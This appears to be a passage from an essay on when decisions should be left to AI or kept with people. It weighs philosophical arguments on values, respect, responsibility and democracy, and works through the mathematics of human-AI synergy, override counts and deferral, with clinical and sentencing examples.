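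Ferrario and colleagues then apply the theory to a person working with an AI system. A patient who never sees the software can be justified in accepting her doctor's conclusion if the doctor and software together form a reliable process. A history of synergy between the two is strong evidence that they do. Synergy is not necessary, because nobody can improve on a system that makes no mistakes, and a doctor who always deferred to such a system would be part of a perfectly reliable process. It is not sufficient either, since two poor predictors can do better together than alone and still be poor.

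Quattrociocchi and colleagues could not accept this account, because they hold that something goes wrong even when the answers are accurate. The two views differ on what a justified belief is for. A reliable process is enough if the purpose is to refer the right patients. But if the doctor must also be able to defend a referral when challenged, she needs some grasp of the reasons for it, and a record of past success gives her only one reason, which is the same for every patient.

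Computational reliabilism also inherits the generality problem from Goldman's theory. Reliability belongs to a type of process used on a type of case, and every case belongs to many types. Software might be right about 95% of adults, 80% of adults over seventy, and an unknown share of adults over seventy with a rare blood disorder. A patient who belongs to all three groups needs to know which figure applies to her. Ferrario and colleagues ask for results broken down by relevant subgroup. This helps until the subgroups become too small to measure, when the doctor can no longer tell from the record whether to trust the output for this patient.

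Ferrario and colleagues note that once-compelling evidence of a system's reliability can become less convincing as methods and standards change. They want hospitals to track software versions and tell users what has changed. A clinic that installs a new version of its referral software, for example, cannot assume that the old version's record still applies.

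## Arguments about values, responsibility and respect

Better software could resolve many objections about what AI systems can know. But some philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists would leave certain decisions to people even if the software never made a mistake. Their reasons concern values, responsibility and the respect owed to people whose lives the decisions will change.

### Weizenbaum on deciding and choosing

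Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, became famous in the 1960s for ELIZA, a chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' sentences back into questions. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) recounts Weizenbaum's alarm at how quickly people became emotionally involved with ELIZA. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued for limits on what people should let computers do.

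*Computer Power and Human Reason* distinguishes deciding from choosing. According to Just Tech's summary, deciding is a computational activity that someone could in principle program. Choosing comes from judgement, which can consider emotions and compare unlike things without first turning them into numbers. Brian Cantwell Smith later similarly contrasted reckoning with judgement.

Weizenbaum accepted that computers could produce court rulings and psychiatric assessments, and that some of these might be correct. He objected that they would do so "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes this passage together with a more cautious one, in which Weizenbaum writes that since nobody now knows how to make computers wise, people ought not now to give them tasks that demand wisdom. The two passages don't fit together well,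 because "always and necessarily" rules out machine judges for good, while the repeated "now" leaves open the possibility of a wise computer in the future.

Weizenbaum regarded computers as outsiders to human affairs. The philosopher James Moor replied in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979) that an outsider can be well informed and competent. A visiting doctor may treat people better than anyone in their own community can, and a computer may be good at choosing antibiotics even though it never gets an infection. Moor's example was MYCIN, a program that applied more than 200 rules to recommend drugs for bacterial infections and could display the rules behind each conclusion. In an early evaluation, experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable.

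Moor also noticed that "bases" could mean either the computer's internal workings or the justifications it gives. If a program produced legal arguments as good as the best judge's, he saw no reason why people must always reject them. Language models now write legal arguments on request, but the research on chains of thought suggests that the written reasons may leave out part of what produced the answer.

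Moor himself proposed that computers should never decide our basic goals and values, or the priorities among them. He thought this limit would exclude very little, because people rarely change their basic values. But people also set priorities among values in ordinary decisions, such as when a patient chooses between having a biopsy and risking a late diagnosis. If such choices count, the limit covers many more decisions than Moor supposed.

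### Fairness in an accurate risk score

An accurate score can also reflect a disputed choice of values. Suppose a court uses software to flag defendants who are likely to be arrested again, and it assesses two groups of 3,000 people. Half of group A and a fifth of group B will be rearrested. The software treats the groups equally by two measures. In each group, it flags 70% of the people who will be rearrested (its sensitivity), and 60% of the people it flags are later rearrested (its precision).

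| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People later rearrested | 1,500 | 600 |
| Flagged correctly | 1,050 | 420 |
| Flagged wrongly | 700 | 280 |
| People not rearrested | 1,500 | 2,400 |
| Share of these flagged wrongly | 47% | 12% |

The last row gives the false positive rate. A person who would have stayed out of trouble is four times as likely to get a flag in group A as in group B. If p is the share of a group that is later rearrested, then

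false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × sensitivity.

When precision and sensitivity are the same for both groups, only the first factor differs. It is 1 for group A and 1/4 for group B, so group A's false positive rate is four times group B's. Raising both precision and sensitivity to 90% reduces the rates to 10% and 2.5%, which is much better for everyone but leaves the ratio unchanged. The inequality disappears only if the software makes no false accusations.

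A designer could equalise the false positive rates instead. But with a sensitivity of 70% and a false positive rate of 30% in both groups, a flag would be right 70% of the time in group A and only 37% of the time in group B. Alexandra Chouldechova set out this conflict in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Unless the groups have equal rates of offending or the predictions are perfect, a score cannot meet all three of these conditions: it is calibrated within each group, future offenders have the same average score in both groups, and non-offenders have the same average score in both groups.

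The best-known dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, reports that it produced more false positives among Black defendants and more false negatives among white ones. Equivant, which owns the program, rejects many of the criticisms, and Susienka notes that much depends on which conception of fairness one uses. A judge might want a high-risk rating to indicate the same risk for every defendant, while defendants who would not reoffend have more reason to care about their chances of being rated high-risk by mistake. More data would not settle which view is right, although it might change the rates themselves. Rearrest is a proxy for offending, and if police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, some of the difference between the groups reflects the patrols.

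Someone has to choose between these measures, as with the referral threshold, but no one has to choose again in every case. A legislature could pick a measure of fairness and require software to meet it. Human judges who sort defendants into high and low risk face the same mathematical trade-off, but usually no one calculates their error rates.

Values fixed in advance can go wrong in cases nobody expected. Susienka describes how Google added hidden instructions to its Gemini image generator in 2024 to encourage diversity. When users asked for German soldiers in 1943 uniforms, the program produced a racially diverse group. Google's aim was reasonable for pictures of scientists, but it hadn't planned for requests where historical accuracy mattered more. Whoever fixes a trade-off in advance therefore needs a way to find out when it is producing bad results, and the authority to change it.

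### Hard choices

Choosing a measure of fairness may be difficult only because people haven't thought about it enough. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues, however, that some choices are hard because no option is best. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, explains Chang's "small-improvement argument" with a choice between two careers. Suppose accountancy offers more financial security, music offers more artistic pleasure, and neither seems better overall.

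Neither career is better than the other, but they are not exactly equal either. If they were, adding $500 a year to the accountant's salary would make accounting better than music, and it doesn't. Chang says that such options are "on a par".

The weak point is the claim that the improved job is not better than music. A sceptic can reply that one career may be slightly better, but that the person's sense of her own values is too rough to detect the difference, much as a bathroom scale doesn't register the weight of a letter. If so, better information, perhaps from software, would help. A defender of Chang can answer that the choice often stays open even for someone who knows both careers well. It is hard to see what observation would decide between these views.

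Kozlovski argues that if Chang is right, people should not let software settle such choices. Tossing a coin is fine between equal options, but options on a par call for a commitment. The person decides to be someone who puts art before security, and this gives her a reason she did not have before. Kozlovski accepts that a programmer could easily write software that picks a career, but the person who obeyed it would lose a chance to shape who she is. Bryce Goodman's *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) also uses parity to argue that there are choices AI cannot and should not resolve.

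Kozlovski extends the argument to companies and whole societies, which may have to choose between helping the worst off and helping those who would benefit most. The argument works less well for them because the musician is shaping her own life, while a judge who chooses between two sentences is shaping someone else's. If one burglar gets three years and another with the same record gets four because their judges have committed themselves to different values, the second has good reason to complain. A society can commit itself once, by voting for a sentencing policy, and software could then apply it. Institutions may not need a commitment at all. For example, a hospital with one free bed and two patients whose claims are on a par could draw lots.

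Under this argument, therefore, AI should not make a society's commitments for it but may still apply them. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, gives a reason for caution even in applying them. He criticises *Noise* (2021), by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, for treating bail as mainly a matter of predicting who will abscond or reoffend. Bail decisions also involve the gravity of the charge and the effect of detention on the defendant's dependants, and there may be no single best way to weigh these against the risk. Some differences between judges would then be reasonable rather than mistaken. Tasioulas accepts that treating like cases alike also matters, and he does not claim that either consideration always outweighs the other.

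In the referral clinic, the argument from hard choices supports letting the patient decide, rather than the doctor or the software. If testing and waiting are on a par for her, a doctor who decides for her takes away her chance to commit herself, just as the software would. Either the doctor or the software can help by ruling out clearly worse options.

### Respect and moral weight

Susienka argues that handing a life-changing decision to AI denies respect to the person it affects, even when the decision is correct. On this view, a defendant loses something when a judge reads out a life sentence that software has produced, even if the judge would have chosen exactly the same sentence. Everyone deserves what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, which people are owed simply because they are moral agents. Judges and doctors also have duties to particular people because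 of their roles. When one of their decisions will change someone's life, respect requires a person to endorse it for that individual, knowing what it will mean for him. Susienka calls this "bearing the moral weight", and she thinks AI cannot do it because it has no self-consciousness and doesn't share human vulnerability.

Many human decisions would also fail this test. A judge with forty bail hearings in a morning can't give much thought to what each decision will mean, and an insurance official who refuses to pay for treatment may never meet the patient. If Susienka is right, replacing these people with software loses less than her examples suggest, and giving them more time would be an improvement whether or not they use AI.

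Susienka's argument also leaves room for decision support. Patients don't feel insulted when a laboratory, rather than their doctor, analyses their blood. She objects to people who report an AI's conclusion without making it their own. A doctor who understands a recommendation, agrees that it suits the patient and explains it face to face could meet her standard. She doubts this would happen often, because people with the power to override a system are under pressure to go along with it. Only evidence from real workplaces can show how often they do.

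One of her supporting arguments is too strong. She writes that probability gives no information about any individual case, so a court that relies on statistics describes people like the defendant rather than judging him. This is Allport's objection again, and the reply is again that human judges also generalise from earlier defendants. A narrower objection still holds, which is that a sentence should not depend on a defendant's postcode or his parents' behaviour, whether a person or a machine decides it.

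Susienka allows for exceptions. A defendant from a group that judges have long treated unfairly might prefer an AI judge, and she would not necessarily stop him. If respect is owed to the defendant, it makes sense that he can waive his claim to a human decision. *The right to human decision* (2026) distinguishes three forms of the right: to contest an AI's decision before a human reviewer, to opt out of AI decisions, and to have machines excluded from some kinds of decision. Susienka's argument about respect fits the opt-out best, because a complete ban would impose human judgement on people who have good reason to fear it.

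### Responsibility gaps

Weizenbaum worried in 1972 that no human would any longer be responsible for "what the machine says", and that nobody would have any basis to challenge it. Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). We normally blame people for harm only if they had some control over it and could have foreseen it. The makers and users of a machine that learns can't fully predict what it will do, and it makes no sense to blame the machine. So when such a machine harms someone, there may be nobody we can fairly hold responsible.

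The argument is strongest for a single unpredictable mistake and weaker for a system in regular use. A hospital may not know which patients its software will wrongly send home, but it can find out that this happens to about 30 in every thousand. It can answer for installing the software, choosing the threshold and continuing to use it. The law can also make institutions pay for harm without proof that anyone was at fault, as it often makes employers pay for their employees' mistakes. This compensates the patient but may not satisfy someone who wants a person to admit wrongdoing.

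Moor thought that people have a continuing responsibility to ask how competent a computer is, how its competence has been demonstrated, and why it is better to use the computer than a person. He feared that economic pressure would stop them from asking. In one example, a company spokesman announces that a computer has decided to lay off 20% of the staff, when it has only listed the employees with the least seniority. The managers made the decision and are using the computer to avoid responsibility for it.

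Adding a human signature can make matters worse. Susienka quotes Karen Yeung's warning, in a 2019 report for the Council of Europe, that people who supervise automated systems may become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for a system they only partly control. An administrator who has eighteen seconds to approve each recommendation is in this position. Her signature makes it easy to find someone to punish, even though punishing her is unfair. An institution that wants to avoid a responsibility gap can give its staff real control or openly accept liability for what its software does.

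Susienka has a different concern. Patients and defendants already know who their doctor or judge is, and she thinks that even when the decision is right, something is missing that a perfect system of compensation would not provide.

### Democratic legitimacy

Susienka's second argument is about the people who hand decisions over. She draws on the philosopher John Dewey's idea that democracy depends on citizens feeling "effective responsibility" for their society, which they lose when they feel that their views don't matter. She expects that citizens would stop seeing decisions as theirs if software worked out their preferences from their data and acted on them. Tasioulas likewise values participation for more than the quality of the policies it produces, because it affirms that citizens are free and equal. He also warns that AI can help officials present political questions as technical ones.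 Daniel Innerarity argues in *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy* (2023) that AI is poorly suited to political decisions by their nature, and that better data would not change this.

These are good reasons for people to make the rules, but weaker reasons for people to apply them. Parliament can vote for a formula that sets housing benefit, publish it, and change it when voters complain. Having an unelected clerk work out the same sum by hand doesn't make the result more democratic.

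Susienka replies that people who apply a law to particular cases keep asking whether it is a good law. She cites Norman Spaulding's claim that, in a free society, every statement about what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it. Some Americans refused to obey the Fugitive Slave Act, and juries have sometimes refused to convict people under laws they thought unjust. Fully automatic enforcement would remove these chances to refuse. But discretion has also protected injustice, as when white juries in the American South refused to convict white men who had killed Black people. Whether discretion improves the law depends on who has it and who can review their decisions. A legislature that automates a rule can partly replace discretion with appeals and regular reviews, if someone reads the complaints.

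### Practical wisdom

Handing over decisions might also weaken people's ability to make them. Eisikovits and Feldman, in *AI and Phronesis* (2022), use Aristotle's idea of phronesis, or practical wisdom, the ability to judge well in particular situations. People develop this ability through practice. Judges who leave more decisions to sentencing tools, and managers who leave more to hiring software, get less practice, so their judgement may decline. Aristotle thought that using this ability is part of living well, so they would lose something valuable even if the decisions improved.

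Eisikovits and Feldman recognise a serious objection, which is that people harmed by bad judgement might ask why they should go on suffering so that judges can stay in practice. Under a proposed compromise called "epistemic heed", people would use their own reason as much as possible while paying careful attention to the output of a superior system. A judge would first reach her own view, then compare it with the system's output and look for the reason for any difference. She would usually follow the system where it was clearly superior. She would learn from her mistakes, and few of them would affect the defendant.

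The compromise takes time, because the judge has to work through every case before she sees the system's answer. It also lets her sometimes reject the system when it is right. Someone who walks to work for exercise gives up her own time, but when a judge practises her judgement by sentencing people, defendants may suffer from her mistakes. Hospitals let trainee surgeons operate under supervision mainly because future patients will need surgeons, rather than because operating is good for the trainees. A similar argument supports epistemic heed, since someone must stay skilled enough to notice when the software fails. This would justify having people work through enough cases to keep their skills, which might be far fewer than all cases.

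### The claims of people harmed by human error

People who suffer from avoidable human mistakes also have a claim to respect. Moor argued that if a computer could diagnose and treat patients much better than doctors, saving lives and reducing suffering, there would be "a powerful moral argument for letting computers decide". This would hold even if people wanted to make the decisions themselves. He went further, suggesting that if computers drove more safely than people, and accidents soared whenever passengers took over, there would be a persuasive case for removing the override.

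The city of Flint, Michigan, used a machine-learning tool to find defective water pipes, but in 2018, under pressure from the community, it went back to human decisions. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, reports that these had a far lower hit rate. He also retells a case in which human attention helped. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, failed an automated background check when she applied for federal housing assistance, and the error was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it.

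Individual stories like these can't show which arrangement is better, so it helps to compare all the people each arrangement harms. Suppose that out of 1,000 people, judges would wrongly detain 150 and software would wrongly detain 100, with 60 people on both lists. Switching to the software would free 90 people whom judges would have detained, but it would detain 40 whom judges would have released. Each of those 40 could object that a judge would have released them, but if the court kept its judges, each of the 90 could object that the software would have released them.

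A defender of human judgement can reply that the software would deprive all 1,000 defendants of the recognition that Susienka describes, and that this loss has to be weighed against the liberty of 50 people. The two losses have no obvious common unit, but the number of wrongful detentions still matters. Recognition might justify one extra wrongful detention per 1,000 defendants, but a hundred would be much harder to defend. Susienka accepts that AI could sometimes be the best option overall. Her argument therefore gives institutions a reason to keep human decisions, but a large enough difference in errors could outweigh it.

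Some legal scholars want the law to recognise the opposite right, which would let those affected demand an automated decision where a machine outperforms people. They say institutions should sometimes have a duty to provide one. This argument depends on a fair comparison showing that the machine does better where the institution will use it, and on the outcomes that matter to the people affected. This is easier to show for finding water pipes than for sentencing, where people disagree about what counts as a mistake.

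### The dispute over a right to a human decision

Susienka names Huq and Tasioulas as advocates of a right to a human decision, but Huq's article reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He considers four possible justifications: the accuracy of decisions across the population, people's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the need for individual and reasoned decisions, and wider effects on society, such as shifts in social power. He finds that none justifies a general right. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes his analysis as still the most significant and systematic treatment of the question.

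Huq proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which would include protections for due process, privacy and equality. He is writing about government decisions to give people benefits or use force against them, mainly those that officials make in large numbers and for which good historical data exist. He also argues that the contrast between human and machine decisions is less sharp than it looks, because people choose the data and design the system. In his view, the dispute is about when people take part rather than whether they do.

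Appeals to a human reviewer, though an obvious safeguard, can increase the number of errors. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* describes a hypothetical automated grading system whose low grades are correct. If mostly wealthy parents appeal, and fallible reviewers raise their children's grades, the results become less accurate overall. The article recommends reviewing the performance of the whole system as well as individual complaints. This would catch mistakes that affect people who never appeal, though an unusual case might still need a person to look at it.

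"Well-calibrated" also needs a definition. The court software's flags are equally reliable for both groups, with 60% precision in each, but its false positive rates are 47% and 12%. A right to equality could require equal precision or equal false positive rates, but imperfect software can't provide both, along with equal sensitivity, for these groups. A court or legislature would therefore still have to choose between conceptions of fairness under Huq's right.

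Tasioulas would keep ultimate authority with people in some cases even if there were always a single correct answer. He compares cancer diagnosis with criminal sentencing. A patient may not care whether a person or a program makes the diagnosis, as long as it is accurate. But he thinks a sentence from a robot judge would lose something important, even if it were less biased and more consistent than a human sentence. The rule of law involves reciprocity between fellow citizens, and a machine can't be a citizen or answer for its decision as a human judge can. He also doubts that a machine's explanation would give a defendant intelligible reasons for his imprisonment.

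The two are closer than this suggests, because Huq would not let machines make ethical or otherwise morally charged judgements. How far they disagree depends on which judgements count as morally charged. Huq includes predictions for bail and sentencing among the tasks that machines could feasibly do. Tasioulas thinks a bail decision must also take account of the charge and any children who depend on the defendant. Both concerns could be met if software estimated the risk and a judge weighed it against everything else. They would be harder to reconcile if a legislature fixed a risk threshold and let the software detain everyone above it. Even if the software were well calibrated and the legislature had chosen the values, no judge would have considered whether to release this particular defendant.

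## Mathematical conditions for a human and an AI to do better together

Institutions often keep a person in charge because they expect the person and the software to catch each other's mistakes. One can calculate when this works, at least for decisions that someone can later mark as right or wrong.

### A thousand cases

Suppose a doctor and a program each answer the same yes-or-no question about 1,000 patients. The doctor answers correctly for 800 and the program for 900. Their errors are independent, so the program is equally accurate on the patients the doctor gets right and the ones she gets wrong.

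| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 720 | 80 |
| Doctor wrong | 180 | 20 |

The doctor then sees the program's answer and makes the final decision. If she always keeps the answer when they agree, the result depends on the 260 patients they disagree about. Suppose she keeps her own answer for 60 of the 80 patients where only she is right, and for 30 of the 180 where only the program is right. Together they are right about 720 + 60 + 150 = 930 patients, which is better than either alone. If she instead keeps her answer for 40 of the 80 and 60 of the 180, they are right about 720 + 40 + 120 = 880, which is better than the doctor alone but worse than the program alone.

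Each correct override adds one to the AI's 900 correct decisions, and each wrong override takes one away. A person can therefore improve on a stronger AI's result only if their correct overrides outnumber their wrong ones.

This is hard because the doctor is right in only 80 of the 260 disagreements. To do as well as the program alone, she must be 180/80 = 2.25 times as likely to keep her answer when she is right as when she is wrong. With independent errors, this ratio equals the program's odds of being right (9 to 1) divided by hers (4 to 1). As the program improves, she has to get better at recognising its mistakes. If it were right in 990 out of 1,000 cases, its odds would be 99 to 1 and the ratio would be almost 25.

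Even a doctor who settled every disagreement with the program correctly would be right about only 980 patients, because she and the program are both wrong about the other 20. Real errors probably overlap more, since a blurred scan is hard for everyone. If both were wrong about 60 patients, they could be right about at most 940, and she would need a ratio of 3.5 to break even. If she were wrong about every patient the program got wrong, she could not correct any of its errors.

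### Seven clinical studies

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves the rule without assuming independence. Its condition, called Human Correction, is that the AI is more likely to be wrong than right when the two disagree and the final decision follows the person. If the AI is the more accurate of the two, and the person always keeps an answer they share, Human Correction is necessary and sufficient for synergy. If the person is more accurate, switching to the AI's answer must instead correct more mistakes than it introduces.

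The conditions also cover people who sometimes abandon an answer that both they and the AI gave. The net loss from doing so is the number of correct shared answers they abandon minus the number of wrong ones. Synergy requires each of two margins to exceed this loss. The first is correct overrides minus wrong ones, and the second is helpful switches to the AI's answer minus harmful ones. These results come from counting cases, so they hold for any person and any software. They describe the record of a successful pair but don't explain how to create such a pair.

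Campagner and colleagues apply the conditions to seven studies in which clinicians answered alone, saw an AI's answer, and then gave a final answer. An override means the clinician kept their first answer when the AI's answer was different.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Correct overrides | Wrong overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
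| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Risk of gut bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |

The first four studies show no synergy, and wrong overrides outnumber correct ones in each. The last three show synergy, and in each the clinicians were more accurate than the AI to begin with. The study with the largest gain was very small, with seven orthopaedists reading 12 X-rays. Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI, and the two that used a real one (colorectal lesions and spinal X-rays) both showed synergy.

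Campagner and colleagues interpret the four failures as a "dominance trap". They suggest that a much stronger AI can make people less willing to correct it, so the pair loses whatever the person could have added.

Their own counts fit a different explanation better, which is that clinicians lost more by rejecting the AI's correct advice than by accepting its wrong advice. In the four failures, clinicians who started with the right answer kept it against wrong advice 85% to 91% of the time, but those who started with a wrong answer also kept it against correct advice 59% to 84% of the time.

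In the bleeding study, clinicians kept 85% of their right answers and 63% of their wrong ones when the AI disagreed. This made them 1.3 times as likely to keep a right answer as a wrong one, but they needed to be 2.1 times as likely for the clinicians and AI to do better together than either did alone. Clinicians in the colitis study were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, keeping 78% and 66%, but the combination still did better than either alone because the AI was less accurate than the clinicians.

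Different explanations for the failures call for different remedies. Campagner and colleagues recommend slowing people down and protecting an active role for their judgement. That would help clinicians who accept advice too easily, but the clinicians in the four failures would have done better to accept more advice. Having to commit to an answer first may have made them reluctant to change it, though comparing seven different tasks can't establish the cause.

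### Why confidence is not enough

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that when a human and an AI disagree, rules such as following whoever is more confident or averaging the two estimates are never safe, even if both parties are perfectly calibrated.

A small example adapted from their proof shows what goes wrong. Of 16 patients, 13 are ill and three are well. The doctor can't tell the three well patients from 12 of the ill ones, so she gives all 15 an 80% chance of illness, and she knows that the remaining patient is ill. The program can't distinguish the three well patients from that remaining patient, so it gives those four a 25% chance of illness and the other 12 a 100% chance. Both are calibrated, since 12 of the doctor's group of 15 are ill (80%), as is one of the program's group of four (25%).

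The average of 80% and 25% is 52.5%, so averaging classifies the three well patients as ill. Following the more confident estimate does the same, because 80% is further from 50% than 25%. If we add 16 similar patients for whom the doctor and the program swap roles, the doctor and the program each make four mistakes alone in 32 patients, but each way of combining their estimates makes six.

The theorem covers every fixed rule that turns two or more calibrated probabilities into a yes or a no. A rule that is guaranteed never to do worse than the least accurate party must essentially always follow the same party, except when another party is completely certain. This exception allows one party to decide while the other corrects only obvious errors, as in a broken-leg case. But 95% confidence is not enough for the guarantee, and people who feel certain are sometimes wrong.

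The doctor can't learn from calibration alone how often patients are ill when her estimate is 80% and the program's is 25%. In the example, every patient with that pair of estimates was well. A clinic that recorded both estimates and the outcomes could discover this and classify all 32 patients correctly. Peng and colleagues conclude that safe collaboration needs either independence between the parties, which a hospital can't ensure, or such a joint record.

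By the theorem, any such rule will fail in some possible setting, though not necessarily in most. The theorem doesn't cover every way of scoring. If a clinic wants a probability rather than a yes or no, and scores it by squared error, averaging the two estimates never does worse than the less accurate one. The theorem also doesn't apply to a doctor who examines the patient again after a disagreement, because she is using more than the two numbers.

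### Knowing where each is stronger

A joint record reveals some simple things, such as which kinds of patient the program handles badly. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) gives the example of a disease whose severity is graded from 0 to 5. Doctors misjudge the grade by 0.75 on average and the program by 0.5. For half the patients, the doctors' average error is 1.15 and the program's is 0.2. For the other half, the doctors' average error is 0.35 and the program's is 0.8.

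In the model, the error of a doctor using the program is a weighted average of the doctor's own error and the program's. If the weights are the same for every patient, the average error lies between the program's 0.5 and the doctors' 0.75, so the pair can't beat the program. But if doctors give their own view a weight of 25% for type 1 patients and 75% for type 2, the average error falls to 0.45. In another example with the same two overall averages, doctors rely on the program mainly where it is worse than they are, and the error rises to 0.79.

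The result about fixed weights applies to averages of errors, not averages of answers. If a doctor says grade 4, the program says grade 2 and the truth is grade 3, the average answer is exactly right even though each was off by one grade. A hospital that averages numerical estimates might therefore be more accurate than either the doctor or the program alone, even with fixed weights.

Donahue and colleagues also show that synergy can't make every group of patients better off than with the doctors alone. In their model, the combined error for each group lies between the doctors' error and the program's. If every group gained, the program would have to be better than the doctors for every group, and the hospital would do best to use it alone. In the example, the average error for type 2 patients rises from 0.35 to 0.46. Their claim that at least one group must do worse is slightly too strong,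 because type 2 patients would be no worse off if the doctors ignored the program completely for them.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A second opinion is worth less if it rests on the same evidence as the first. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and a program each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag raises a patient's chance of having the disease to 6.5%, and two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. But if both flags come from the same smudge on the same scan, the chance stays at 6.5%.

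Treating overlapping evidence as independent is called correlation neglect. Amin and colleagues cite experiments in which people did this, and they model how it affects decisions made with AI. In their model, AI improves a person's decisions by the value of its information beyond what the person already knows, minus a penalty for using that information badly. The penalty is zero for a perfect reasoner, so AI advice can never hurt them, but for anyone else it can exceed the value and make their decisions worse.

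In the main version of the model, a person estimates a quantity from background knowledge of strength b and their own information of strength h, and the AI adds information of strength a. Strength here means precision, which is one divided by the variance. A fraction λ of the AI's information is already known to the person. The expected squared errors are

- 1/(b + h) for the person alone,
- 1/(b + a) for the AI alone,
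- 1/T + 2λa/T² for a person who uses the AI but ignores the overlap, where T = b + h + a.

The table works these out for b = h = 1 and an overlap of 60%. The last column is for a perfect reasoner.

| Strength of the AI's information | Person alone | AI alone | Both, ignoring the overlap | Both, allowing for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
| 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.556 | 0.480 | 0.459 |
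| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

When the person ignores the overlap, a weak AI (strength below 0.4) does slight harm, a middling one (0.4 to about 1.2) produces synergy, and a stronger one does better alone. If the overlap is below 50%, even a weak AI helps. If it is above 75% (with these values of b and h), combining the person and the AI is never the best choice, and the clinic should use whichever is stronger alone.

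Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is "inevitable" as AI improves, unless people get better at using it. This assumes that the AI can keep gaining information. In their model, the AI can use only the facts it has access to, so if much of what matters is never recorded, it may never outperform a person who uses its advice. If it does, the case for automation rests entirely on people's misuse of the advice, since a person who reasoned perfectly would always add something.

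The gain can be tiny, however. With the strong AI, even perfect reasoning reduces the error only from 0.400 to 0.397. Ferrario and colleagues object that the usual definition of synergy includes any gain, however small, regardless of the time, effort and training needed to achieve it. A hospital might reasonably decide that reducing the error by 0.003 doesn't justify the extra time a doctor would spend.

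### Passing cases to a person

In the arrangements so far, the person sees every case. Under deferral, the software decides some cases itself and passes the others to a person, who decides them alone. The simplest version goes back at least to Chow's 1970 work on rejection and assigns a fixed penalty to each handover. If the penalty for handing a case to a doctor is a tenth of the penalty for a mistake, the software should hand over any case where its chance of being wrong is above 10%.

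That rule takes no account of whether the doctor would do better. A scan that is hard for the program may be hard for her too, while she may be much better at some cases that are easy for the program. Madras and colleagues address this in *Predict Responsibly* (2018) by treating the person and the AI as two experts with different strengths. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train two functions, one that predicts the answer and one that decides who should give it. They point out that the second task is hard because the expert may have information that the system lacks.

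Training the two functions together can produce more right answers. Suppose the 1,000 patients are 800 adults and 200 children. The doctor is right about 610 of the adults and 190 of the children, and a general program is right about 720 and 180. If the program passes the children to the doctor, the total is 720 + 190 = 910. A program specialised in adults is right about 776 adults but only 120 children. Alone, it gives 896 right answers, slightly fewer than the general program's 900, but if it passes the children to the doctor, the total is 776 + 190 = 966.

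Finding such a pair of functions can be extremely hard. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) studies the case where both functions are linear, meaning that each adds up weighted measurements and compares the total with a cut-off. Without deferral, a computer can efficiently find a linear rule that makes no mistakes on the training data, if one exists. Once deferral is allowed, no efficient method is guaranteed to find a pair that does noticeably better than a coin toss, even if a perfect pair exists, unless the complexity classes NP and RP are equal. Most computer scientists assume they are not.

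In the proof, the person always answers "well". The system can then answer "ill" only for patients whom it both keeps and classifies as ill, so it has to learn two linear boundaries at once, a problem already known to be hard. This is a worst case, and few doctors behave like that. Mozannar and colleagues provide an exact method that works for moderately sized problems, and a faster approximate one that did well in their tests. Collecting the data may be a more practical obstacle, because training requires both the person's answer and the correct answer for each case.

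Under deferral, a doctor can't accept wrong advice because she gets none, but the program replaces her for every patient it keeps. In the example, she decides the cases of 200 children and has no part in those of 800 adults. A hospital that wants a person to decide every case can't use deferral, however accurate it is.

### Goals the models take for granted

All these models score decisions against ground truth, the correct answer that someone establishes later. Ferrario and colleagues note that synergy can therefore be measured only on past cases, so a doctor can't use it to decide whether to trust her own judgement or the AI's about her current patient. To measure synergy, a hospital has to record the doctor's judgement before she saw the advice, the advice itself, and her final decision, as well as the outcome.

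The models also depend on agreement about what counts as a better result. In the first example, the doctor made 60 correct overrides and 30 wrong ones, and the pair's score rose from 900 to 930. Suppose each correct override spared a healthy patient a needless referral, and each wrong one sent home a patient with cancer. If a missed cancer is ten times as bad as a needless referral, her overrides prevented 60 units of harm and caused 300. The pair achieved synergy in accuracy, but patients would have been better off with the program alone. Her overrides do more good than harm only if a missed cancer is less than twice as bad as a needless referral.

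A clinic could choose that weight and put it into the formula. But where people disagree about which decisions are mistakes, as they do over criminal sentences, nobody can count a judge's correct and wrong overrides.

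## Tests of people against machines

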